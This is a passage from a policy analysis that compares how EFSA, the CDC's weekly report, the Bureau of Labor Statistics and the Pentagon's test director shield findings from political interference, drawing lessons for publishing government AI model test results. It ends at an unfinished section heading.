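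A dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate put this arrangement under heavy pressure. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans. The two bodies looked at somewhat different evidence. The cancer agency relied on published research, including studies of commercial weedkillers containing glyphosate and other chemicals, while EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used manufacturers' unpublished studies. EFSA recorded in its report that one country's experts disagreed with its conclusion, and nearly 100 scientists then urged the Commission to disregard that conclusion.

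The Commission had first proposed renewing glyphosate's approval for 15 years. When the member states failed to agree, it temporarily extended the old approval and asked the European Chemicals Agency for another assessment, which also did not find glyphosate carcinogenic. In November 2017 a majority of member states accepted a five-year renewal. Governments had shortened the approval in response to public opposition, and nobody had to rewrite EFSA's conclusion to justify that. Anyone could read the finding and see how far the decision departed from it.

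EFSA's independence did less to protect the evidence it worked from. A German government institute had written the first draft of the assessment, and in 2019 researchers commissioned by members of the European Parliament reported that the institute had copied long passages from the manufacturers' application. The institute defended this as normal practice where it agreed with the text. EFSA had also refused to release parts of the manufacturers' studies, but the EU's General Court annulled those refusals the same year. The EU then changed the law so that EFSA normally publishes the studies companies submit. The AI Office could avoid some of these problems by running its own tests, which is why its right of access to models is so important.

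The process was also slow. Two years passed between EFSA's first conclusion and the five-year renewal. Manufacturers applied for the next renewal in December 2019, but EFSA did not finish its assessment until July 2023, so the Commission had to extend the existing approval by a year. The member states deadlocked again, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years in November 2023. Glyphosate stayed on the market throughout, so the delays did its makers little harm.

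On that timetable, a finding about an AI model would come too late to be useful. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the model's release, and even that was late for some customers. But EFSA spent most of those years reviewing a huge body of evidence, and governments spent much of the rest trying to form a majority. EFSA's separation from the Commission doesn't itself make it slow. In 2011 an EFSA task force identified Egyptian fenugreek seeds as the likely source of a deadly E. coli outbreak about six weeks after Germany reported the outbreak.

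The EU could give the AI panel the same duty to publish as the European Food Safety Authority without copying the approval process for pesticides. For example, it could require the secretariat to publish each alert within 30 days, with dangerous details removed, along with the AI Office's reasons for acting on the alert or closing it. Commissioners would still decide what to do about the model. The office would need little extra time, since it already has to assess each alert within two weeks.

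## Political review of the CDC's weekly report and the US rules on scientific integrity

The European Food Safety Authority must by law publish its opinions, whereas the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, has relied mainly on custom to keep politicians from interfering with its findings. The CDC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose secretary is a political appointee. The CDC's journal, the Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report, gives doctors and health departments technical findings about outbreaks, often early enough to act on them.

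### The journal's normal clearance

*Introduction and overview*, part of a study of the journal's statistics, lists the reviews a report has to pass before it appears: clearance by the CDC, a reading by subject specialists where needed, and a review by the journal's editors. There is no outside peer review. Sonja Rasmussen, a former editor-in-chief, explained in Inside Medicine's *Here's the Covid-19 vaccine paper the CDC censored* that internal review can be fast in an emergency, and that the journal's reports have to be consistent with the CDC's recommendations because people regard the journal as the agency's voice.

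Appointees have an argument for seeing MMWR reports in advance. According to *Tips for Publishing in the MMWR Weekly*, a presentation for prospective authors, publication signals approval by the CDC, HHS and ultimately the US government, and most reports end by recommending a public health action. A secretary can reasonably ask to know about such a recommendation beforehand, and perhaps to dispute it, but has a much weaker claim to do the same with the data behind it.

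Before 2020, HHS officials did not see drafts or summaries of forthcoming reports. Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's principal deputy director, called this a "firewall" between the editors and political officials. The separation was only a longstanding practice, so appointees could break it without changing any law.

### Changes and delays in 2020

On February 25, 2020, a CDC official warned reporters that the coronavirus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life. The next day, the White House began requiring the vice president's office to approve media requests about the virus. Officials refused some of the CDC's requests to hold telephone briefings and did not answer others, and the agency held none until mid-June.

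Political pressure on the journal began in May. Alex Azar, the health secretary, was unhappy with a report by Schuchat on the government's early response. According to two former CDC officials, he threatened to take over approval of the journal if the agency did not change its process. The CDC then began sending summaries of forthcoming reports to appointees, including Michael Caputo, who ran HHS's public affairs office, and his adviser Paul Alexander. The summaries gave them time to object before publication, but no formal power to edit.

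The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority, investigated for more than two years. In October 2022 it concluded that political appointees had tried to alter, rebut or delay at least 19 CDC reports and succeeded in altering or delaying at least five.

Some of the changes were small. On May 21, Alexander asked for a new title for a report on how the virus had reached the country from Europe, and for a sentence praising the administration's containment measures. The CDC refused to add the praise but changed the title to say that early spread had been "limited". In July he criticised a report on an outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia, and the editors rewrote its opening sentence and removed its only reference to schools. In October, after a suggestion from Brett Giroir, an assistant secretary at HHS, the CDC changed the title of a report on an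 outbreak that began with a 13-year-old. None of these edits altered the data, but they changed the parts of a report that a busy doctor or journalist is most likely to read.

The delays ranged from a day to more than nine weeks. On May 13, Caputo told officials to hold an alert about a dangerous inflammatory illness in children who had had the virus, and the CDC released it the next afternoon. Two reports on illness in children were due on August 7 and came out a week later. The CDC released the Georgia report two days late, about 15 minutes after its director, Robert Redfield, finished testifying to Congress.

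The longest delay was to a report on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Caputo and Alexander promoted as a coronavirus treatment. The report found that prescriptions in March 2020 were 80 times as high as a year earlier, although there was little evidence that the drug worked. It was due on June 30. Alexander asked in an email whether this was the article "we were shelving", and it did not appear until September 4, 66 days late.

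In an August 8 email, Alexander demanded that the journal immediately stop all its reports until he could read and adjust them. He said they were incomplete and misleading, and he wanted them to be "fair and balanced". He also called them attacks on the administration, which makes it hard to treat his objections as purely scientific. One of the journal's editors testified that her superior had told her to delete the email, and that she understood the instruction came from Redfield. Redfield denied giving it, and HHS said it had archived the email, as Alonso-Zaldivar reported in *House panel alleges Trump officials attacked CDC reports about coronavirus spread*. In September, two days after a Politico reporter asked HHS about Alexander, the CDC took him off the mailing list. He left the department within a week.

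Republicans on the panel rejected the charge of interference. The House Oversight Committee's *Select Subcommittee Witness Confirms No Politicization of CDC Scientific Publications* (2020) quotes Charlotte Kent, the editor-in-chief, who testified that she had protected the journal's scientific integrity and that nobody outside the CDC had delayed a report. Her testimony deserves weight because she was a career official with direct knowledge. It also leaves the cause of the hydroxychloroquine delay uncertain. But it doesn't rule out political delay, since Redfield, who asked to delay the Georgia report, was a political appointee inside the CDC. The editors probably protected the data but gave way on some wording and timing.

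### The bird flu studies of 2025

HHS ordered a pause in most of its agencies' public communications in January 2025, just after Trump returned to office. Officials said they needed time to staff the public relations team that would oversee those communications. The CDC's weekly report missed two issues, its first such gap in decades.

The pause held up several reports, including three finished studies of bird flu, which was spreading among dairy cattle. One examined infected pet cats in the homes of dairy workers, another covered traces of the virus in wastewater, and the third tested cattle vets for antibodies. CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal* reported that when the pause began to lift, HHS appointees and the acting CDC director, Susan Monarez, still refused career officials' repeated requests to publish the three studies. The account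 comes from unnamed health officials, and neither HHS nor the CDC immediately responded to it.

Monarez instead relayed an order to publish something on the health risks of wildfires, days after Trump had criticised California's Democratic governor over fires there. Staff scrambled to find studies, and some said they complied because they feared for their jobs. The research addressed a real danger, but the order went further than anything the House panel had found in 2020, because appointees were now choosing the journal's subjects as well as objecting to its reports.

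The study of vets appeared on February 13. It found antibodies in three of 150 vets, which suggested that the virus was infecting people without anyone noticing. The cat study followed on February 20. If both were meant for the first cancelled issue, on January 23, they were three and four weeks late. It is unclear how long the wastewater study was delayed.

Officials gave only the administrative reason for the delay, which would have been easier to defend if they had identified a flaw in the studies. Other controls lasted longer than the pause. NPR's *Unease grows at the CDC as Trump administration keeps grip on research* found that appointees had added new layers of review and were giving most instructions about permitted topics by phone or in person. Spoken instructions leave later investigators little evidence. The House panel could reconstruct the events of 2020 largely because Alexander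 had put his demands in emails.

### A vaccine study and a dispute over method

In 2026 Jay Bhattacharya, an appointee who was temporarily leading the CDC while also running the National Institutes of Health, delayed a study that estimated how well the latest covid vaccine had protected healthy adults. He gave a scientific reason, objecting to the study's method. The study had been due on March 19, and the CDC formally rejected it in April.

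The study used a test-negative design. Researchers test patients who seek care for similar symptoms, then compare the odds of vaccination between those who test positive for the virus and those who test negative. If the odds are half as high in the positive group, the estimated effectiveness is 50%. The study found that the vaccine cut emergency and urgent care visits by about 50% and hospital admissions by about 55%.

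The method can mislead if vaccinated people differ from others in ways the researchers don't measure, such as how much they avoid infection. *CDC Declines to Publish Study on COVID-19 Vaccine* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Bhattacharya argued the estimate would be biased and that nobody could say in which direction. The National Memo's *Interim CDC Chief Censors Research Proving Benefits Of COVID Vaccination* quotes an opinion article in which he also announced a new CDC journal with outside peer review.

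His objection was serious, but the timing counts against it. The study had already passed scientific clearance, and the journal had published flu vaccine estimates based on the same method a week before the covid study was due. HHS said Bhattacharya had not been in a position to review the flu report. The Washington Post's *CDC won’t publish report showing covid shots cut likelihood of hospital visits* reported that a department spokesman first attributed the concerns to Bhattacharya but later said the journal's own editorial assessment had led to the rejection.

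The study appeared in JAMA Network Open, a peer-reviewed medical journal, on June 23, 96 days later than first scheduled. *CDC's chief blocked a covid vaccine study*, in the Washington Post, quotes Natalie Dean, a biostatistician who wrote an accompanying commentary, as saying there was no scientific reason to reject it. The study had now passed the kind of check that Bhattacharya wanted, though peer review doesn't prove that an estimate is unbiased. The researchers could take it to another journal partly because some of them worked outside government. A government AI tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer can't take blocked findings elsewhere.

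### The journal in late 2026

The journal still publishes uncomfortable findings. CDC's *MMWR Weekly* (2026) lists reports on measles outbreaks, a fatal human case of bird flu and a hantavirus outbreak linked to a cruise ship, the last of them on November 5. But according to CDC's *MMWR Staff*, the editor-in-chief has been serving only in an acting capacity since January, which may make it harder to resist pressure from superiors.

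Slow clearance has also begun to push urgent findings out of the CDC's own channels. In September 2026, CDC scientists proposed a health alert about measles in newborns and unvaccinated women of childbearing age, and heard nothing back for more than a month. Erica Schwartz, the agency's director since the summer, told AP that she had asked them to use an outside medical journal because it would be quicker. She blamed a staff shortage in the clearance office. Her explanation is plausible, since the CDC has lost about 30% of its workforce since early 2025, but a doctor waiting for advice can't tell whether a delay comes from a staff shortage or a political hold.

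Political appointees may gain more control at the CDC. SEJ's *Proposed CDC Science Office Could Tighten Political Control At Agency* (2026) describes a plan for a separate science office at the top of the agency. The proposed office had no funding in June.

### Executive Order 14303

Federal agencies already had scientific integrity policies against this kind of interference in 2020. These policies generally bar officials from suppressing or distorting findings for political reasons, and let staff report violations. President Obama told agencies to adopt them in 2009, and President Biden ordered agencies to strengthen them in January 2021. But because they are executive branch rules, the officials they restrain often work for the people who enforce them, and a new president can replace the policies.

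Trump revoked Biden's memorandum on his first day back in office. On May 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025). It returned agencies to the scientific integrity policies they had on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, until they wrote new ones. Where an old policy conflicts with the order, the order prevails.

The order requires federal science to be reproducible, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review, among other standards. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind findings likely to substantially affect important policies or business decisions, with exceptions for national security and confidential business information.

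Each agency head designates a "senior appointee" to oversee enforcement. This can be a presidential appointee, someone performing such an appointee's duties, or a non-career member of the senior executive service, the top tier of federal managers. The senior appointee's process must provide for correcting scientific information after a violation. The senior appointee does not discipline staff directly, but may refer a case to human resources if the conduct may also have broken the agency's own policies. The senior appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process, but does not have to consult them about a particular correction.

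The government argues that career staff and outside groups can distort science too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the order as a way to rebuild public trust. The order's examples include CDC guidance on reopening schools that incorporated edits from a teachers' union, and a fisheries assessment that relied on a worst-case projection its authors thought was very likely wrong. A federal appeals court overturned that assessment. *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, from the free-market think tank CEI, praises the order for confronting unreliable research and points to its protection for dissenting views.

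Critics object mainly to who enforces the order. In an open letter organised by the campaign group Stand Up for Science, thousands of scientists warned that appointees could invoke rigour to discredit findings they disliked and punish the staff who produced them. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, also disputes the order's account of falling trust in scientists.

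The order's wording supports the critics on enforcement. It defines scientific misconduct narrowly, as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. But an appointee may correct information after a violation of any of the order's requirements, including the requirement to be transparent about how likely an assumption is, which scientists can disagree about in good faith. The order also makes this internal process the only way to handle alleged violations, unless another law requires otherwise. A scientist who thought an appointee had abused the standards would therefore have to complain through a process that another appointee controls.

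Bhattacharya was already running the CDC, so he could stop the vaccine study without relying on the order. The case still shows how hard it can be to tell a sincere demand for rigour from a political veto. A requirement to publish the objection, the authors' reply and an outside statistician's opinion would have let readers judge for themselves.

### How the order reaches AI testers

The order covers every federal employee who produces or communicates scientific information, whatever their job title, and agencies must hold contractors to the same rules where practicable. Its definition of scientific information includes engineering and statistics, so it covers benchmark scores from the AI testing centre at NIST. The Commerce Department's 2008 rule on research communications predates January 2021 and can continue to apply where it doesn't conflict with the order. The order also adds a separate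 route for correcting the science.

The agency head here is probably Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He could designate NIST's director, Arvind Raman, or an appointee with no technical background. It is unclear who holds the role.

Some of the order's standards would improve AI findings. For example, if the centre had released the data and analysis behind its two scores for GLM-5.2, readers could have worked out why the scores differed.

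The order also discourages agencies from basing decisions on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. An appointee who wanted to play down a result from testing a model with reduced safeguards could call that set-up overly precautionary. The testers could reply that it is pertinent because people regularly break safeguards.

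The order's duty to publish data would be hard to enforce against a halt like the one in June 2026. The order gives nobody a right to sue, and it requires publication only as far as practicable. For national security work, its requirements apply only to the extent that the agency head decides. Much of the centre's testing concerns hacking and weapons, so Lutnick could apply the provisions on correcting findings to that work while exempting it from the duty to publish.

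## Release rules for US jobs figures and the 2025 dismissal of the statistics chief

The CDC relied on custom to keep appointees away from its reports, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Department of Labor, has written rules. Its monthly jobs report gives the unemployment rate and estimates how many jobs the US economy has gained or lost, so it can move markets and embarrass a president. The president appoints the commissioner who runs the bureau to a four-year term, with the Senate's consent. The commissioner is the only political appointee among about 2,000 staff, according to Smith in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*.

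In August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report. The bureau has since published more weak reports, including one a month before the 2026 midterm elections.

### The rules on release

The rules grew out of a dispute under President Nixon. In 1971 his administration ended the bureau's monthly press briefings after a career official played down a fall in unemployment that the labor secretary was praising. Congress responded by holding monthly hearings on the unemployment rate. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the present rules, Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, in 1985.

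The Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024), the current version, requires agencies to announce the date and time of each release for the coming year. They may change a date only in special, unforeseen circumstances and must fully explain why. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Release and Dissemination Policy*, the bureau usually publishes its dates the previous fall and releases its most important figures at 8:30 a.m. Because these dates are public, an official can't quietly delay a bad report until after a hearing, as the CDC's director did in 2020.

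The president receives the figures through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, usually on the afternoon before release. Executive branch employees may not comment publicly until 30 minutes after release, except for staff the agency has designated to explain technical points. Until 2024, the ban lasted an hour. None of the 12 public comments supported shortening it, and some warned that doing so would make people suspect political interference.

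Agencies have mostly kept to their schedules. OMB counted more than 3,700 releases under the directive in the ten years before the 2024 revision, and knew of only five that were unexpectedly late by half an hour or more. The longest of those delays was two hours.

But the directive is only an executive branch rule. An OMB official appointed by the president can grant an agency exceptions to most of it, including the calendar and the limits on early access, if the agency shows that the exception is necessary. OMB can also rewrite the directive, as it did in 2024.

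Congress has put some broader duties into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* lists four: statistical agencies must produce relevant and timely information, be credible and accurate, be objective, and keep respondents' answers confidential. The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024) spells out these duties in regulation. It took effect in December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office, and it is unclear how far departments have put it into practice. An administration could repeal the regulation, but the four duties would remain in the statute. These duties do not protect a commissioner's job.

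### One release, hour by hour

The report for December 2025 came out on Friday, January 9, 2026. Like every jobs report, it combined two surveys. The Census Bureau interviews households to estimate unemployment, and BLS asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they employ. BLS normally stops collecting employers' answers for the first estimate on the Monday before publication, which was January 5.

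Career staff then calculate the estimates. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, told CNN that the commissioner first sees the numbers on the Wednesday before publication. By then staff have finished them and locked them into the computer system.

On Thursday afternoon, White House economic officials receive an advance copy of the jobs figures and sign agreements to keep it confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures* (2026). They also write a summary for the president. At 8:20 p.m. on January 8, Trump posted a chart from that summary on social media, about 12 hours early.

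The next steps followed a procedure described in the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026). At 8:00 a.m. on Friday, technicians started moving the files, which a software block kept off the public server until 8:30. BLS then published the report, which showed 50,000 new jobs in December and unemployment of 4.4%. Its staff had to wait for an internal "all clear" before answering outside questions. Other officials could comment from 9:00, half an hour before the stock market opened.

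Trump's post broke the embargo but did not alter the finding. His chart showed 654,000 more private-sector jobs since January and 181,000 fewer government jobs, and he called the numbers "amazing". The full report, published the next morning, showed that 2025 had the smallest annual job gain outside a recession since 2003.

The White House called the disclosure inadvertent and said it was reviewing its procedures, according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday* (2026). Erica Groshen, the commissioner from 2013 to 2017, said early disclosure can in theory bring fines or jail, but that offenders have typically faced mild consequences. Traders hardly reacted. Saphir explains in *Some U.S. jobs data was posted early on Truth Social* that they could not have worked out December's private-sector gain from the chart, because it combined that figure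 with revisions to earlier months.

Career staff have also broken the rules. In May 2024 a contractor started a file transfer at 7:58 instead of 8:00, just before a safeguard took effect, and the software put inflation figures online 31 minutes early. That August, a revision to the employment figures was 34 minutes late, and staff gave the numbers to people who phoned or emailed in the meantime. The inspector general attributed the failures to weak software safeguards, training and oversight, all of which BLS has since tightened.

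### The report that led to the dismissal

On August 1, 2025, BLS estimated that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and its estimate for June from 147,000 to 14,000, according to USAFacts' *What goes into the monthly jobs report?* (2025). Together, the revisions lowered the estimates by 258,000 jobs.

Later that day, Trump fired McEntarfer, whom President Biden had appointed. NOTUS's *Trump’s War on Labor Data Didn’t Change the Economic Outlook* quotes his claim, for which he gave no evidence, that the July figures were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad".

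Former commissioners appointed by presidents of both parties disputed the charge. Beach said there was "no way for that to happen", because the commissioner does not collect the numbers and sees them only once they are final. Groshen, an Obama appointee, agreed. She and other experts argued in *Reliability of jobs data* that even an ill-intentioned commissioner could not meddle with the data in the short run without anyone noticing. Over several years, however, a commissioner could influence methods, staffing and budgets.

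Revisions happen because many employers answer late. In 2024, BLS had answers from about 60% of participating employers for its first estimate and about 90% for its third, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The first estimate of a month's job growth has a margin of error of about 130,000. The downward revisions for May and June were each about that size, so they were large but can be explained without manipulation.

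Trump had grounds to complain about accuracy. Most of the 14 experts GAO interviewed said large revisions can be a problem. The share of sampled employers who respond fell from 62% in 2015 to 42% in 2025, which makes the estimates less reliable. But replacing the commissioner does not persuade more employers to respond. The administration also abolished three committees of outside experts that had advised BLS on its data, and GAO found the bureau had no plan to replace their regular advice.

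A summary is more exposed to pressure from a political superior than the figures it describes. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage BLS Commissioner Firing* recalls that Larry Greenfeld lost his post as head of the Bureau of Justice Statistics in 2005 after he refused to alter a summary of survey results on traffic stops to suit political appointees in the Justice Department. One person can easily reword a summary, but hundreds of people and a largely automated system produce the numbers that Trump accused McEntarfer of changing.

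### What happened to the post and the calendar

William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran BLS for the next year. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republican senators opposed it. He then nominated Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026, but senators were voting on dozens of nominees at once, so the margin is weak evidence of their opinion of him.

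In *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Mutikani (2026) reports that Matsumoto promised to let career staff approve any change to data or methods and to announce it in advance. Hours before the Senate vote, BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

BLS kept to its release calendar through September 2025, but a government shutdown then stopped it from collecting data for 43 days. It never published an unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in the history of the household survey. *U.S. Economy Adds 64,000 Jobs in November but Loses 105,000 in October* (Nelson, 2025) covers the report in which BLS released both months' payroll figures. Nobody appears to have used the shutdown to hide bad news, since the delayed figures showed a heavy loss. The published calendar also made the gap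 obvious.

The last BLS report before the midterms, published on October 2, 2026, was a poor one for the president's party. *Hiring slows in September with job growth of 29K* (Henderson, 2026) reports that BLS also lowered its August figure and revised a small gain in July to a loss. BLS later raised September's figure from 29,000 to 60,000, then cut it to 3,000 on December 4. *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the bureau attributed the December changes to late reports from employers and new seasonal adjustments. Since BLS revised its figures both up and down under a commissioner Trump chose, it is hard to argue that McEntarfer was behind the earlier revisions.

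### Whether people still trust the figures

Investors still use the jobs report. The Associated Press wrote that the January 9 release helped push stock prices up and bond yields slightly down. Traders evidently thought the report contained real information, but their reaction doesn't show whether they trusted it as much as they had before August 2025.

Experts remain broadly confident in BLS. All 14 experts GAO interviewed agreed that BLS uses accepted statistical methods, and 12 thought the jobs report was accurate enough for economic and business decisions. GAO chose them for their expertise, so they do not represent the public. An economist at the think tank CEI told NOTUS that he believed BLS was operating in good faith.

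There is less evidence about the public. Brookings (2026) concluded from Pew and NORC surveys that average trust has probably been falling steadily, but found no single, readily available measure of it. A gradual decline can't show the effect of one dismissal. BLS employees thought the risk serious enough to defend their work publicly in September 2025. WBHM's *You can trust the jobs report, Labor Department workers urge public* quotes their statement that the bureau publishes its sources and methods and revises its data on a set schedule.

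The dismissal of a commissioner may also matter less than staff losing job protection. The administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees, mostly in policy work, into a category with weaker protection. Groshen told Mutikani she feared this would include staff at statistical agencies, who produce numbers that affect policy but do not make policy themselves. More than a third of the bureau's senior positions were already vacant at the start of 2026.

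### What an AI testing centre could copy

The Department of Commerce's *Economic and Demographic Statistical Product Releases* (2012) applies Directive No. 3 to the department's statistical agencies. The department also houses the US AI testing centre, which is not one of those agencies. Howard Lutnick can therefore easily delay the centre's AI findings, but not the economic figures he also oversees.

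An annual calendar would not work for AI tests, because companies release models irregularly and often change their plans. The centre could instead fix the interval between test and publication. It could announce each test when it starts, without naming an unreleased model, and publish the finding within 14 days of finishing or on the day the model launches, whichever is later. Outsiders would then notice if a report never appeared. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, and published it on July 17, five days before the deadline this rule would have set.

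The early-access rule would be easier to adopt. Lutnick could receive the final text on the afternoon before publication, too late to edit it but early enough to prepare a response. Developers would need to see a draft sooner to correct errors and fix weaknesses. Security reviewers would also have to finish before staff locked the text.

BLS must normally announce a planned change in method at least three monthly reports ahead. A testing centre can't always wait that long, as UK AISI found in 2026 when new models came close to a perfect score on some of its hacking tests. In such cases, a centre could run the old and new tests together for a while and publish both results. It could also adopt the directive's requirement to explain any unscheduled revision in full, which would have applied to CAISI's two different scores for GLM-5.2.

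Jobs figures are harder to block than AI safety tests because they come from many employers, and no single one can stop the report by refusing to answer. An AI company can prevent a test of its model by refusing to take part. A small testing team also has to interpret its results more than BLS does, and its director can read and influence every report. A testing body that copied the bureau's release rules would still lack the protection BLS gets from its size and automation.

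BLS keeps jobs figures secret before release because someone who sees them early can trade on them. That danger ends once everybody has the figures, but instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards become more dangerous as more people read them. An AI release rule would therefore need an exception for dangerous details, and someone would have to decide when it applied. The centre could limit that discretion by requiring a signed reason for each cut, giving public notice that it had withheld something, and sending the full text to a congressional committee cleared to read it.

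## The Pentagon's test director, an appointee who reports to Congress

The US Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses secret technology and sends the full results to congressional committees cleared to read them. The director oversees trials in which ordinary troops use a new weapon under realistic combat conditions. The armed services run most of these trials. The director's office, known as DOT&E, approves the plans, can send observers, and reports on whether the weapon works.

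Congress created the test director's office in 1983. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), lawmakers worried that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. The M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Army had taken the Bradley Fighting Vehicle far into development without a full test programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reports that the Bradley could not meet its requirements for weight, crossing water or the number of soldiers it carried. The services wanted these weapons and also tested them, so they had a reason to play down bad results.

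### What the secretary can do to a report

The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. Section 139 of title 10, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the president to choose a civilian solely for fitness and without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director for any reason but must give that reason to both houses of Congress. This protects the director less than a limit on removal would, but more than the law protected Collin Burns at CAISI.

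The director advises the defense secretary and may speak to the secretary or deputy secretary without anyone else's approval. The office is independent of the officials who buy weapons and has a right to any department records the director considers necessary. CAISI has no comparable right to an AI company's records.

By January 31 each year, the director must send a summary of the department's testing to the secretary and Congress at the same time. The heads of the military departments can comment in an appendix. If they miss the director's deadline, the summary can go out without their comments.

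The director also writes a separate report on each major weapon, stating whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, section 4171 of the U.S. Code, requires that the congressional defense committees receive this report with "precisely the same content" as the secretary's copy. The secretary may attach comments, and may buy the weapon despite a bad report, but may not edit the text or keep it from the committees. The rule protects only the submitted report, so a secretary could still press for changes to a draft.

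Manufacturers usually build a small first batch of a weapon, called low-rate initial production, which supplies units for testing. The department cannot make a final decision to take a major programme beyond that stage until the committees have the director's report. If the department decides to use or fund a weapon before then, the report must follow as soon as practicable.

This gives the director leverage too. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) describes a dispute over the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. The Navy had postponed the aircraft's wide-area search system to a second version, and the director's office thought the planned tests of that version were inadequate. The office told the Navy it would not submit the report needed for full production until the two sides agreed on a better plan. They agreed, and production went ahead on schedule. The office probably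 got a better test, but it did so by threatening to withhold a finding.

### How secret findings reach Congress

The reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses, whose members and cleared staff can read classified material. The committees can refuse to fund a weapon that failed, and they can question the director, who must comply with their requests for information. A secretary who classifies a report therefore keeps it from the public but not from these committees.

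The June 2026 executive order on AI testing does not provide for sending findings to Congress. A rule like section 4171 would require the agencies to give a congressional committee the text that the White House receives, at the same time. The committee could then compare the finding with the action officials took on the model, without anyone having to publish instructions for an attack.

But committee members could not tell the public what they had read, and a majority loyal to the president might ignore it. So the arrangement works better if outsiders know enough to ask questions, which is one reason Congress also requires an unclassified annual report.

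### The Enhanced Combat Helmet

The Marine Corps wanted a new helmet to meet an urgent need. Shortly before the first acceptance test, the director's office issued a common standard for testing helmets, which forced the Marines to change their planned procedures. The helmet failed, partly because of problems with the test methods. It passed a second test in late 2011 under revised methods. The manufacturer then made a change that weakened the helmet, and it failed a small-arms test in June 2012. After a redesign, it passed a third acceptance test in April 2013.

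The office and the Marines still disagreed about what the results meant. A helmet can stop a bullet but still bend inwards far enough to injure the wearer. The office, using advice from the Armed Forces Medical Examiner, reported that this bending posed a serious risk of injury or death. The Marine Corps maintained that the health effects were unknown. Its own test agency joined the office in recommending more research with medical experts.

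The Marine Corps decided the helmet was better than the one its troops already had and moved to full production. This may well have been right, since a helmet can be dangerous in some circumstances and still be safer than the one it replaces. The office did not have to withdraw its warning for the purchase to go ahead.

Programme officials told GAO that they had lost about 12 months and $2 million during operational testing. They partly blamed the office's requirements, along with the helmet's problems and contract negotiations. The office attributed most of the delay to the manufacturing problems and to extra tests that the programme had chosen to run.

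### Public and restricted versions of the annual report

Officials can weaken an office like this without changing its findings. For fiscal 2021, the office issued a public version of its annual report and a more detailed, restricted version labelled "controlled unclassified information". That label covers material that is not classified but that officials still restrict.

The law at the time required an unclassified version only if the report was classified. The restricted version was not classified, so the office could legally leave details out of the public one. In December 2022, Congress changed the law to require a version with no controls on who may read it whenever the main report is classified or controlled. But the U.S. Code does not specify how much detail that version must contain, so a director could still comply with one that says very little.

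On July 30, 2026, the director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports that had been on the office's website. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

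The danger is real, because AI can search thousands of pages for related weaknesses much faster than an analyst can. But this is a better reason to edit future reports than to hide old ones, which foreign governments have had years to copy. The office did not remove all the files, and on August 17 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that anyone with the direct links could still open the reports. POGO published its own archive and argued that the restriction appeared to break a separate law requiring the department to post its reports to Congress on a public website.

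At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". The department attributes the restriction to Henninger, not to the defense secretary. Evidently, a director can be independent of the officials who buy weapons and still not favour publication.

Outside auditors have faced similar restrictions. Earlier in 2026, defense officials blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it controlled unclassified information. GAO had published its assessments of the aircraft for more than 20 years.

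### The May 2025 staff cut

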